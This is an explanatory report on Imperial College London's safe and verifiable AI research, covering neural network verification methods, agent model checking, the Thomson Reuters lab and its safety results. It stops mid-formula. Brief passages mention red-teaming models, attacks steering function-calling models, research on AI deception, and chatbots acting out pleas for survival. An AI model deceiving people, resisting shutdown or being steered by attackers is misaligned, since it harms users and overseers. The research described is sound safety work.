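# Imperial College London's research on safe and verifiable AI

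## The groups, their partners and their policy work

Imperial College London is a British university that specialises in science, engineering, medicine and business. Several of its research groups, most of them in the Department of Computing, work on making AI systems safe. Some try to prove mathematically that a system will behave as required. Others restrict what a system can do, or design systems whose decisions a person can question and overturn. A newer lab, which Imperial runs with the information company Thomson Reuters, trains large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and evaluates them mainly by testing. How much confidence the work deserves depends a good deal on whether it relies on proof or testing.

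### Proving and testing

A neural network that reads handwritten digits might take as input a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 255 (white). If it answers "7" for a clear picture of a 7, a user would want the same answer when a slightly noisy camera changes each pixel by up to two brightness levels. Each pixel can then take about five values, which makes roughly 5⁷⁸⁴, or 10⁵⁴⁸, possible images. An engineer who tests a million of them at random and finds no mistake has learned that mistakes are probably rare. But some could still exist, and someone trying to fool the network will not pick images at random.

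Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case covered, instead of testing some cases. The precise requirement is the specification. For an image x and a limit ε (here two brightness levels), it could read:

for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

A network that meets this specification is locally robust at x, meaning that no change to x within the stated limit changes the network's decision. The property is called local because it applies only to x, so another picture of a 7 needs its own proof. Robustness does not imply accuracy, since a network that answered "7" to every image would be perfectly robust.

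The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A verifier can easily be sound without being complete. For example, it might calculate rough upper and lower bounds on the score the network gives each digit across all the permitted images. If the lowest possible score for "7" is higher than the highest possible score for every other digit, the property is proved. If the bounds overlap, there may be a real failure, or the bounds may just be too loose. A verifier that stops there and reports "unknown" is sound but incomplete. A complete verifier has to continue until it settles the question, which may take impractically long for a large network.

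### Who does what

Alessio Lomuscio, Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence, leads the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab, the group most directly concerned with verification. Its open-source tools include Venus and VeriNet for neural networks, and MCMAS for systems of several interacting agents. The lab's partners include the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The lab says it now also aims to work on conversational assistants and agents that run business workflows, but its published tools mostly address smaller and better-defined systems.

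Francesco Belardinelli, a senior lecturer, heads the Formal Methods in AI lab. The lab mainly studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for the results of its actions. Imperial lists current doctoral projects in the lab on shielding (blocking an agent's unsafe actions), safe learning among several agents, and provable limits to what an agent forgets as it learns new tasks. A former student, Francis Rhys Ward, wrote a doctoral thesis on defining and measuring deception in AI agents.

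Francesca Toni, Professor in Computational Logic, and Francesco Leofante work on explanation at the Centre for Explainable Artificial Intelligence. The centre is concerned with whether a person affected by a decision can understand and challenge the reasons for it.

Two university-wide bodies house parts of this work. I-X, an AI initiative at the White City campus, brings together over 200 researchers from 20 departments, according to its *Contact Us* page. The department's directory, *Artificial Intelligence*, places Lomuscio and Alessandra Russo, Professor in Applied Computational Logic, at I-X. Russo also co-directs the Human and Artificial Intelligence theme of the School of Convergence Science, which Imperial set up for research across disciplines.

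Other Imperial researchers study AI risks with different methods. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Matthieu Meeus and others in the Computational Privacy Group planted invented sentences in a model's training data to see what it memorised. They could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times, but could detect longer ones repeated far more often.

Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and colleagues reported in 2018 that their AI Clinician, trained on intensive-care records, chose better sepsis treatments on average than doctors had. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues disputed that it had learned an optimal strategy. This is hard to settle from past records, because patients whose doctors happened to agree with the system may have been less ill.

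Sergio Maffeis's group works on the security of function-calling models, which can trigger actions in other software. The worry is that an attacker could influence which action the model selects.

Murray Shanahan, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. On this view, a chatbot that pleads for its survival does not necessarily want to survive, but it could still do harm by acting out the part.

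### The doctoral centre

Many of the verification and explanation researchers have helped to run the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI. King's College London leads the centre in collaboration with Imperial, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, paid for its student intakes. The four-year PhD centres on symbolic AI, which represents facts and rules in an explicit language that people can read and programs can check. This relates fairly directly to verification, because a system can only be checked against rules that have been written down.

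Michael Luck of King's was the founding Director of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, and Lomuscio was the founding Deputy Director. The centre's *People* page also lists Toni, Fariba Sadri, Natalia Criado and Daniele Magazzeni as founding co-directors. Elizabeth Black is now Director, according to King's College London's page *Professor Elizabeth Black*, and Belardinelli is her deputy. Russo is on the current leadership team.

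In *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), King's College London announced funding for five yearly intakes and around 65 students, starting in September 2019. The centre received a share of the £100 million, which was the total for a UK-wide programme. Meroño Peñuela (2021) advertised 12 fully funded places for entry in September 2022, a typical year. Industry partners have committed over £1 million more, according to *Training the next generation of experts* by the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI.

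The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI) had five annual intakes starting in 2019, the last in 2023. Its Mapping the Arts and Humanities directory entry, updated in October 2026, still lists it as active, and Lomuscio's lab still names it as a route for new students. But Imperial's part in any successor looks uncertain. The centre has advertised "aligned" studentships for students registered at King's College London, who join its activities on other funding. King's has also started a successor programme, STaR-AI, which it describes as drawing on researchers from across King's, and it does not mention Imperial.

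### The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab

Imperial's largest recent commitment in this area is a joint lab with Thomson Reuters, which the two announced in December 2025. Ntumba, in *Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London announce new Frontier AI Lab*, described a five-year partnership with plans for more than a dozen PhD students and guaranteed multi-year funding, but did not give a sum. The lab formally launched on 18 May 2026 (Langley, 2026, *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership*). The Department of Computing hosts the lab, which is the School of Convergence Science's first strategic partnership with industry.

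Russo is Director. The two Associate Directors are Jonathan Richard Schwarz, Head of AI Research at Thomson Reuters and a visiting professor at Imperial, and Felix Steffek, Professor of Law at the University of Cambridge. Schwarz therefore works for the company whose products the research may improve, which is common in industrial partnerships but relevant to judging the results. Recruitment seems to be at an early stage, since Imperial has listed one PhD student, Shengzhuang Chen, though the list may be out of date.

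Safety accounts for a minority of the lab's output so far, although most descriptions of the lab mention it first. Imperial College London's *Featured publications* lists 14 distinct works, four of them under "AI safety and evaluations". Only one of the four, Red-Bandit, is directly about unsafe behaviour. It is a tool for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures) that learns during the attack which style of prompt works best. The other three are about measurement, such as choosing a small set of test questions that predicts a model's full score. The work most similar to that of the verification groups, SEM-CTRL, is listed under "Model training and reasoning". It guarantees that a language model's output obeys stated constraints by enforcing them as the model generates the output.

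A second list, the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications*, adds five works, bringing the total to 19. Two of the five concern a model's values, so on a strict count three of the 19 works are about safety. A looser count of six would include three more: SEM-CTRL; a benchmark for models that assess compliance with AI regulation; and a test of whether models giving legal advice detect that the user has left out a vital fact.

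The biggest item is the August 2026 report on Thomson, a language model for legal, tax and news work. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters anyone can download). The final training run cost under $450,000 in computing, and the whole programme about $40 million. Thomson averaged 78.5% across their benchmarks, against 73.0% for Qwen and 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. These results mainly concern capability. The safety work is in the part of the report on the model's values, which Imperial co-authored. Silverman, in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, credits the joint lab with the method for changing those values and with methods that kept the model from losing old skills while it learned new ones.

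The method works on the model's internals. The researchers give the model two sets of prompts, one that elicits the unwanted behaviour and one neutral, and record its internal activations just before it begins to answer. Subtracting one average from the other, and scaling the result to length one, gives a direction v. They then change a weight matrix W by an amount ΔW = b(vᵀW), choosing the vector b so that vᵀb = −λ. It follows that

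vᵀ(W + ΔW) = (1 − λ)vᵀW,

so the matrix's output along v shrinks by the fraction λ. Many choices of b satisfy the condition. The standard one is b = −λv. The lab instead shifts the correction towards those outputs where a small change disturbs the model's predictions least. A further round of training then teaches the model to prefer answers that fit the Public AI Constitution, a published set of principles that draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

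The lab calls the resulting model Snowdon. On a benchmark of geopolitically contested questions, with five language models as judges, its score rose by roughly 75 points. General capability stayed within a point of its starting value, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points. If those were the only numbers, this would look like a nearly free improvement. But Chen and colleagues also ran a much broader safety suite of 11,167 prompts, and there Snowdon did badly. These are the pass rates with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on:

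| Risk category | Qwen (starting model) | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information reliability | 94.7% | 65.2% | 89.8% |
| Fairness and viewpoint handling | 97.8% | 72.4% | 93.8% |
| Harmful content and misuse | 93.4% | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| Refusal calibration | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| All seven categories | 95.9% | 78.8% | 93.4% |

Snowdon failed about one case in five and Qwen about one in 25. The 0.8-point figure came from a narrower test with reasoning switched off. That setting does not explain the gap, because Snowdon's overall pass rate on the broad suite was 78.8% with reasoning on or off. The edit was meant to stop the model deflecting sensitive political questions, and it plausibly also weakened the model's caution elsewhere, though these figures don't establish the cause. The smaller Snowdon model lost less, passing 87.7% against 89.2% for the model it started from. Later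 training also recovered most of the loss in Thomson, which still finished below the Qwen model it came from. Thomson was more politically neutral than Qwen, scoring 97.3% against 51.5% on a separate benchmark.

The exact percentages warrant caution because another language model did the grading, nobody calibrated its verdicts against human judgement, and the suite left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the results as "a general safety certification". This is all testing in the sense set out above, so it guarantees nothing about prompts outside the suite.

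### The AI Alliance

Imperial also belongs to the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, reported the launch on 5 December 2023. In its launch statement, the AI Alliance listed Imperial as a partner and quoted Bob Shorten, head of Imperial's Dyson School of Design Engineering, who called the university a founding member.

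Membership requires little that an outsider could check. According to AI Alliance's *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?*, the "general consensus" is that a member takes an active part in at least one focus area or project, "and/or" supports the community. Safe and trusted AI is one of six focus areas, which also include hardware and advocacy. The Alliance also looks for members willing to commit resources to significant projects. AI Alliance's *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?* lists money, skilled people, software and computing power as possible resources.

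Neither the launch statement nor the university's own announcement linked Imperial to a named project. In the announcement, *Imperial joins international AI Alliance*, Martineau quoted Shorten as looking forward to "engaging with the Alliance community". Membership is therefore evidence that Imperial favours open development, but we can learn little from it about what Imperial has contributed to safety.

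### Policy work

University policy work includes research on regulation and evidence submitted to parliamentary committees, both of which put claims on record that others can examine. The benchmark for assessing regulatory compliance, which Steffek co-authored, is an example of such research. Universities also train officials and bring people together, which produces no findings to check but may well have more influence.

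The Imperial Policy Forum, the university's link with policymakers, says it wants to help shape AI governance by connecting policymakers with experts in assurance, security and privacy. It also runs a training programme, the AI Policy Fellowship. According to the forum's *From Theory to Practice*, twenty senior civil servants spent nine months on their own projects in the 2025 programme, with four in-person sessions and Imperial academics as mentors. One project examined whether explainable AI could suit safety-critical uses, and another how to adapt language models to summarise evidence for government. At the final session, staff from the government's AI incubator and its Evaluation Task Force sensibly advised the fellows to record how long a task takes and how often it goes wrong before introducing an AI tool, and to use randomised comparisons where possible. This advice came from government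 and is not an Imperial research result.

Imperial also hosts policymakers at its events. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech at Base One, the university's space for technology companies, and told developers not to release systems whose risks they cannot adequately control (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*). He had also sat on the panel at the Frontier AI Research Lab's launch in May. These events show that Imperial has access to the people who make AI policy, but they don't show whether its research has changed any particular decision.

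## Proving that a neural network is robust

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state local robustness in terms of the scores that a network gives the possible labels. Write fₖ(x) for the score of label k on image x, and t for the label that scores highest, which is the network's answer. The condition is then

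fₜ(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every label j ≠ t and every x′ within ε of x at each pixel.

An x′ that breaks the condition is a counterexample. Verifiers normally treat pixel values as real numbers, so there are infinitely many x′ to consider. The problem is manageable only because a typical network consists of very simple parts.

### From a network to a set of constraints

The most common of these parts is the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Between one layer of ReLUs and the next, the network computes only weighted sums. Once we know which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving zero), the whole network is a linear function, which standard optimisation software can handle easily. But different images switch on different ReLUs, which makes the problem hard.

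Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, gave each ReLU one yes-or-no variable to record this. For a ReLU with input a and output r, they wrote four constraints:

- r ≥ a
- r ≤ a + Mδ
- r ≥ 0
- r ≤ M(1 − δ)

Here δ is 0 or 1, and M is a constant larger than any value the unit can reach. If δ = 0, the first two constraints force r = a, and the third then requires a ≥ 0, so the ReLU is on. If δ = 1, the last two force r = 0, and the first requires a ≤ 0, so the ReLU is off. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

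Lomuscio and Maganti proved that a network can turn some input in a set I into some output in a set O exactly when these constraints, together with linear constraints describing I and O, have a solution. To check robustness, we let I be the permitted images and O the outputs where another label scores at least as high as t. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the network is robust at x. A few months earlier, Guy Katz and colleagues had released Reluplex, a method for similar problems that relied on a different kind of solver.

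The first networks were small. One had 48 ReLUs and balanced a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Lomuscio and Maganti checked four specifications, each requiring the network to rate a push to the right well above a push to the left in some range of situations. They proved three. For the fourth, the solver took under a second to find a state near the left end of the track in which the controller pushed the wrong way. On a somewhat larger network for swinging up a jointed arm, the solver took from about half a second to 47 seconds, so difficulty depends on the question as well as the size of the network.

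### Venus and VeriNet

With n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and trying them all is hopeless for all but tiny networks. Branch and bound avoids most of them by splitting a problem into cases and discarding each case once a computed bound settles it. A very small network is enough to see how this works. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

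Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 0.6. This is true because y never exceeds 0.5, but a verifier has to prove it from bounds.

The crudest method tracks an interval for each unit. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y ≤ 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is too loose because it combines the highest value of the first ReLU, which occurs only when x = 1, with the lowest value of the second, which occurs only when x ≤ 0.5.

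The triangle relaxation keeps track of x. It replaces the bent graph of each ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it. For the first ReLU, the top edge of the triangle gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second, the two lower edges give ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ x − 0.5. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5),

which is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. That is better, but still above 0.6.

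There are now two cases for the first ReLU. If it is on, x lies between 0 and 1 and the first term is x, so y ≤ x − max(0, x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5. If it is off, x is at most 0, both terms vanish and y = 0. In both cases y is below 0.6, which completes the proof.

The second case also illustrates the idea behind Venus. If the first ReLU is off, then x ≤ 0, so x − 0.5 is negative and the second ReLU must be off too. "First off, second on" can never occur, so a solver that uses this dependency has three combinations to consider instead of four. Larger networks can contain many such dependencies, and each one may remove a large part of the search. Elena Botoeva, Panagiotis Kouvaros, Jan Kronqvist, Lomuscio and Ruth Misener, an optimisation researcher at Imperial, introduced the method in 2020. Venus adds dependencies to the mixed-integer program as extra constraints while the solver runs. It also uses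 them to choose splits that leave fewer yes-or-no variables to decide. Imperial College London's *Assured Autonomy* describes Venus as sound and complete for ReLU networks.

VeriNet, by Patrick Henriksen and Lomuscio, relies more on calculating bounds. Its main technique, symbolic interval propagation, passes formulas in terms of the original inputs through the network, whereas the plain interval method passes only numbers. VeriNet bounded each unit between two parallel lines, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). In the example above, this gives y ≤ 0.25x + 0.625, or at most 0.875, which is tighter than plain intervals and looser than the full triangle. Such formulas are useful because they take little computation for large networks.

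VeriNet then passes the linear approximation to a solver. If the solver fails to prove the property, VeriNet searches for a real counterexample by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most favours a wrong label. If the search fails, VeriNet splits a unit into cases and tries again. It chooses the split partly by how much it should tighten the bounds in later layers. Unlike Venus, VeriNet handles smooth units such as sigmoids. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University built their verifier, Debona, from VeriNet's code.

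### How the tools compared with others

In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, the organisers run every entry on the same benchmarks with time limits. In 2021 a correct answer normally earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 100. The organisers then rescaled the scores so that the best tool on each of the eight scored benchmarks received 100. Bak and colleagues ranked VeriNet second among twelve teams' tools with 701.2 points, behind α,β-CROWN, a tool from researchers at several American universities, with 779.2. VeriNet ran on ordinary processors, while the other leading tools used graphics processors.

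Venus came seventh with 189.2 points. Its developers entered it in only three benchmarks, so its score was 63% of the 300 points it could have earned. The ranking therefore partly reflects how many kinds of network a tool supports, as Brix and colleagues acknowledge. Teams could also propose benchmarks and tune their tools to them, and the VeriNet team proposed one of the eight benchmarks.

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) ranks VeriNet third of eleven, behind α,β-CROWN, which won again, and MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich. Venus did not take part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, none from Imperial, with α,β-CROWN still first. A team can stay away for many reasons, so Imperial's absence doesn't show that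 its tools have fallen behind, but its good competition results are now several years old.

### From pixel noise to realistic changes

Venus has had at least one industrial trial. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Trent Kyono and colleagues applied it to two systems Boeing had developed. They used it to find the conditions under which the systems could operate safely, and to produce counterexamples where safety could not be guaranteed. They concluded that formal verification was applicable to these systems, but not that the systems were safe.

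Much of the lab's later work changes the specification. A limit on each pixel poorly describes what happens to a real camera. If a camera tilts by a few degrees, some pixels change from black to white, although a person sees the same road sign. Raising ε enough to cover the tilt would also admit images that are mostly noise. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates how much each pixel can change under a geometric change such as a rotation, and bounds the result with several straight lines per pixel.

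Benedikt Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) did something similar for camera shake, blurring and sharpening. In the simplest case, if x is the sharp image and Bx the fully blurred one, a partly blurred image is (1 − s)x + sBx, for a blur strength s between 0 and 1. This is linear in s, so they could add the blur to the front of the network as a linear layer. The verifier then searches over one number instead of thousands of pixels. They verified networks on standard benchmarks where the earlier method they compared against could certify nothing.

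More realistic changes have often produced worse results. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers the changes in perspective caused by camera movement, with Venus as the verifier. When the camera rolled by up to 5°, which only rotates the picture, the proportion of cases certified robust was 61% for handwritten digits and 69% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects. When it pitched up or down by up to 5°, the figures were 5% and 10%. For traffic signs, the proportion was zero under all six camera movements. The bounds are approximate, so an uncertified case isn't necessarily a real failure, but having no certified cases is a poor result for networks meant for driving.

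Another extension covers systems in which a network's outputs feed into a set of explicit rules. For example, a network might read two handwritten digits and a symbolic component might add them, taking account of the network's uncertainty. If the network gives the right digit a probability of at least 0.9 in each image under any permitted noise, the system gives the right sum a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), by Vasileios Manginas, Lomuscio and others, passes bounds through both parts in this way. The paper shows that computing an exact answer is intractable in general. Its approximate method scaled exponentially better than solver-based ones on a standard benchmark, and the team used it to verify a safety property in a driving task.

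### H²V and Safe Intelligence

The largest models for which the lab has reported results required a different method, H²V, which does not analyse units individually. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) introduced it in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*. Suppose an image may be rotated, shrunk and shifted, and let g be the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label after a given change. The network is robust if g stays above zero for every permitted change.

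H²V first threads a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through every point of a region, through the space of possible changes. Each change then corresponds to a position s on the line. If g doesn't vary too abruptly, then for some constant H

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ H |s − s′|^(1/d),

where d is the number of quantities that can change, such as the angle and the scale. Running the network at a few positions therefore gives a lower limit on g everywhere between them. The method tries further positions and refines the limit until it is above zero along the whole line or a failure turns up.

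The method scales well to large networks because each step only requires running the network. However, the number of steps can grow quickly with d, so the method suits changes described by a few parameters much better than independent noise in every pixel. Zhang and colleagues applied it to image networks of up to 152 layers, to vision transformers (image models with an architecture similar to that of language models) and to networks that classify video. According to a profile of the company Safe Intelligence by the conference organiser AI Engineer, the image models had up to 300 million adjustable parameters.

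H²V's guarantee is weaker than Venus's, though, because H²V has to estimate H from the positions it has tried. If the estimate is too low, the supposed lower limit is wrong and the method can declare a fragile network robust. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which H²V is provably sound, and use heuristics to reduce the risk when those conditions don't hold. They found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmarks, some designed to expose unsound verifiers. Outside the stated conditions, a positive answer is therefore good evidence of robustness but not proof.

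Lomuscio founded Safe Intelligence in 2021 to commercialise this kind of work and is its chief technology officer. Steven Willmott is chief executive. According to Amadeus Capital Partners' *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI* (2025), the company raised £4.15 million in February 2025 in a seed round that Amadeus led and OTB Ventures and Vsquared Ventures joined. Its main platform looks for weaknesses in neural networks and decision trees that process images or tables, and can retrain them to be more robust. Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* mentions lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft among the intended uses.

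A newer product, Spec27, tests AI agents and other applications built on language models. A customer writes rules for what an agent may do, such as never offering a discount above 10%, and the software generates tests from them. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, which customers often don't have. In *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With a Brain the Size of a Planet*, Willmott (2026) called this testing analogous to the company's verification work but did not claim that it gives the same guarantee.

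The university lab has similar ambitions. Lomuscio's website lists vision-language models, which take both images and text, and agents that act in the physical world as research themes since 2025. So far these are mostly stated goals. The closest published results seem to be those for H²V, which concern models that classify images or video. A proof that a model always labels a rotated photograph correctly would not cover what a vision-language model writes about the photograph or what an agent does next.

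### Cost, scope and rounding

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that exact verification of common types of network is NP-complete. The running time of every known method therefore rises steeply in the worst case. The best tools can prove some properties of networks with more than a million neurons, but networks with a few million are still a challenge.

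Two networks from the 2021 competition show how much harder it can be to prove robustness for a larger network. One had 6,244 ReLUs and the other 14,436. With each pixel allowed to change by one brightness level in 255, a standard attack failed to fool the smaller network on 62% of images, and a fast bounding method proved robustness on 57%. For the larger network, the figures were 70% and 23%. The share of images that neither method could settle rose from 5% to 46%. More careful bounds and branch and bound can close some of this gap, but they take longer.

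One reply is that some safety-critical networks are small. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers often use as a benchmark, has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. It is also a partial answer to the complaint that local robustness is a narrow property. One of its specifications requires that, whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never rate a strong turn left or right as the worst option. This covers a whole region of inputs and concerns what the system should do, whereas local robustness only requires that the answer stay the same near one example. But someone has to be able to write such a requirement down, and it is hard to see what the formula would be for a chatbot's honesty.

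The objection about rounding applies even to proofs that succeed. Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round after every operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that in theory never decreases as its input increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a very slightly larger input gives 0.93749994. They report that such discrepancies can be large enough to invalidate many of the verifiers' proofs.

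In 2017, Lomuscio and Maganti allowed a small amount of slack in the constraints, usually a total of 10⁻⁶, so that the solver would also find near-solutions and be less likely to declare a property proved by mistake. They chose this figure as a rule of thumb and did not derive it from the rounding in a particular network. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for checking counterexamples, which makes wrong claims of failure easier to catch but does not by itself validate a proof.

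In principle, one could verify the actual code instead. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, and on average the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly. Requiring a margin may be more practical. If a verifier proves that the correct label leads by more than η, and η exceeds the largest rounding error possible in that lead, the conclusion also holds for the program that runs. This requires a reliable estimate of the rounding error, and networks with a very narrow lead would lose their certificates.

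## Verifying and restricting agents that act

An agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next, so its specification has to cover whole sequences of events, unlike that of an image classifier, which gives one answer to one input. Model checking automatically checks such a specification, written in logic, against all reachable states of a system model. Lomuscio's group first applied it to hand-programmed agents, then turned to agents run by neural networks.

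### MCMAS

MCMAS is the group's model checker for systems of several interacting agents, and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab still distributes it. The user describes each agent in a language called ISPL, as Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi explain in *MCMAS* (2015). A description lists the agent's private variables, the actions it can take in each private state, and how the variables change once every agent has acted. A special agent, the environment, represents everything else, such as an unreliable network. The user then adds the possible starting states and the specifications to check.

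The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so MCMAS represents a set of states with a true-or-false formula instead of listing them one by one. For example, three true-or-false variables x₁, x₂ and x₃ give eight states, and the formula "x₂ and x₃" represents the two states in which x₂ and x₃ are both true. MCMAS stores these formulas as ordered binary decision diagrams, which test the variables in a fixed order and merge branches that lead to the same result. In one small example, this shrinks a tree of 15 nodes to five. The saving depends heavily on the order of the variables, and a good order can speed up the calculation by orders of magnitude.

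Specifications can concern time (something always holds, or eventually will), knowledge, and strategy (a group of agents can bring something about no matter what the others do). An agent might seem able to achieve its goal only because it acts differently in two situations that look identical to it, which it could do only by guessing. MCMAS has an option to exclude such strategies.

The rule for knowledge is that an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state that the agent cannot tell apart from the present one. If lᵢ(s) is what agent i can observe in state s, then

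agent i knows φ in s exactly when φ holds in every reachable s′ with lᵢ(s′) = lᵢ(s).

To apply the rule, MCMAS finds the states where φ is false, adds every state that agent i cannot tell apart from one of them, and removes them all from the reachable set. Agent i knows φ in the states that remain.

Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate this with a Sender that has to get one bit, 0 or 1, to a Receiver over a channel that may lose messages in either direction. Sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. Receiver waits for the bit and then keeps acknowledging it. Suppose the bit is 0. Until a message arrives, Receiver cannot tell this situation from one in which the bit is 1, so it does not know the bit. Once the message arrives, Receiver knows the bit is 0, but Sender cannot tell whether the message got through until it receives an acknowledgement. In every reachable state where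 Sender has an acknowledgement, Receiver has the bit, so Sender then knows that Receiver knows the bit is 0.

A stronger specification requires common knowledge, meaning that both agents know the bit is 0, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The agents lack common knowledge even after the acknowledgement arrives, because Receiver cannot tell whether it got through. If it had not, Sender could not rule out that Receiver had received nothing, and a Receiver that had received nothing could not rule out that the bit was 1. Common knowledge fails whenever a chain of such doubts leads to a state where the fact is false.

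Distinctions like these matter in security, where two parties that set up a secret key may each need to know that the other knows they share it. MCMAS proves properties of the ISPL description, so someone still has to make sure that the real software matches it.

### Agents run by neural networks

In MCMAS a person writes the rules by which an agent acts. In a trained agent a neural network takes their place, and its inputs are usually real numbers, so the system can have infinitely many states. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, dealt with this by extending the mixed-integer encoding of ReLU networks. They wrote similar constraints for the environment and chained the two together:

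state → network → action → environment → next state → network → …

The variables for the next state become the network's inputs at the following step. The agent is safe after k steps if the solver finds no sequence of k steps from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one.

The environment may respond to an action in several ways. With three responses at each step, k steps produce 3ᵏ histories, or 729 for six steps and 59,049 for ten. The team tried putting all the histories into one large program, and also writing a separate program for each history and solving several at once. Either way, the problem grows with the number of steps.

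Their test case was VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. It consists of nine neural networks with 100 ReLUs each. In the scenario, the pilot's aircraft is descending towards another that is flying level about 130 feet below, and 25 seconds remain before they lose horizontal separation. The pilot responds to each advisory with one of three accelerations. The specification requires a vertical gap of more than 100 feet after k seconds.

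For an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, Akintunde and colleagues proved the aircraft safe at each of the first six steps. With the separate programs running in parallel, the proof took 0.6 seconds for one step, 40 seconds for four and 797 seconds for six. With four steps, the single large program timed out after two hours. For a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the parallel method took 1.7 seconds to find a failure at the third step. The system had issued a climb instruction every second, but the gap still fell to 97.7 feet.

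The team later calculated tighter bounds on the variables, and the single program then settled the ten-step question for the 19.5-foot descent in about half a second. For a descent of 43.5 feet per second, no version of the method finished within an hour. The team also trained a small network to cross a slippery three-by-three grid with two holes. The separate programs did better on this task, proving in 111 seconds that the agent would avoid the holes at the tenth step, though the time roughly tripled with each of the last few steps. The single program needed 58 minutes for eight steps and timed out at nine. The agent was not guaranteed to reach its goal within any number of steps tested.

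The short horizon is a serious limitation. In the aircraft scenario, the ten steps end 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so the proof does not cover the most dangerous moment. Researchers cannot simply remove the limit. Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a system will eventually reach a given condition, because the network and environment together can simulate any computer program.

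A sound but incomplete method is still possible. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gave the first sound method for verifying agents run by recurrent networks over an unlimited number of steps. Recurrent networks carry information from one step to the next. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) extended the approach to systems of several agents with memory and to a richer language for describing properties over time.

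### Shielding an agent while it learns

These methods check a network after training, but an agent that learns by trial and error in the real world could do damage during training. A shield, which blocks unsafe actions, can operate from the first step.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments with finitely many states, some of them unsafe. Their shield guarantees that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p, both during training and afterwards. It first calculates β(s), the lowest risk that any way of acting could achieve from state s. This is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise,

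β(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′),

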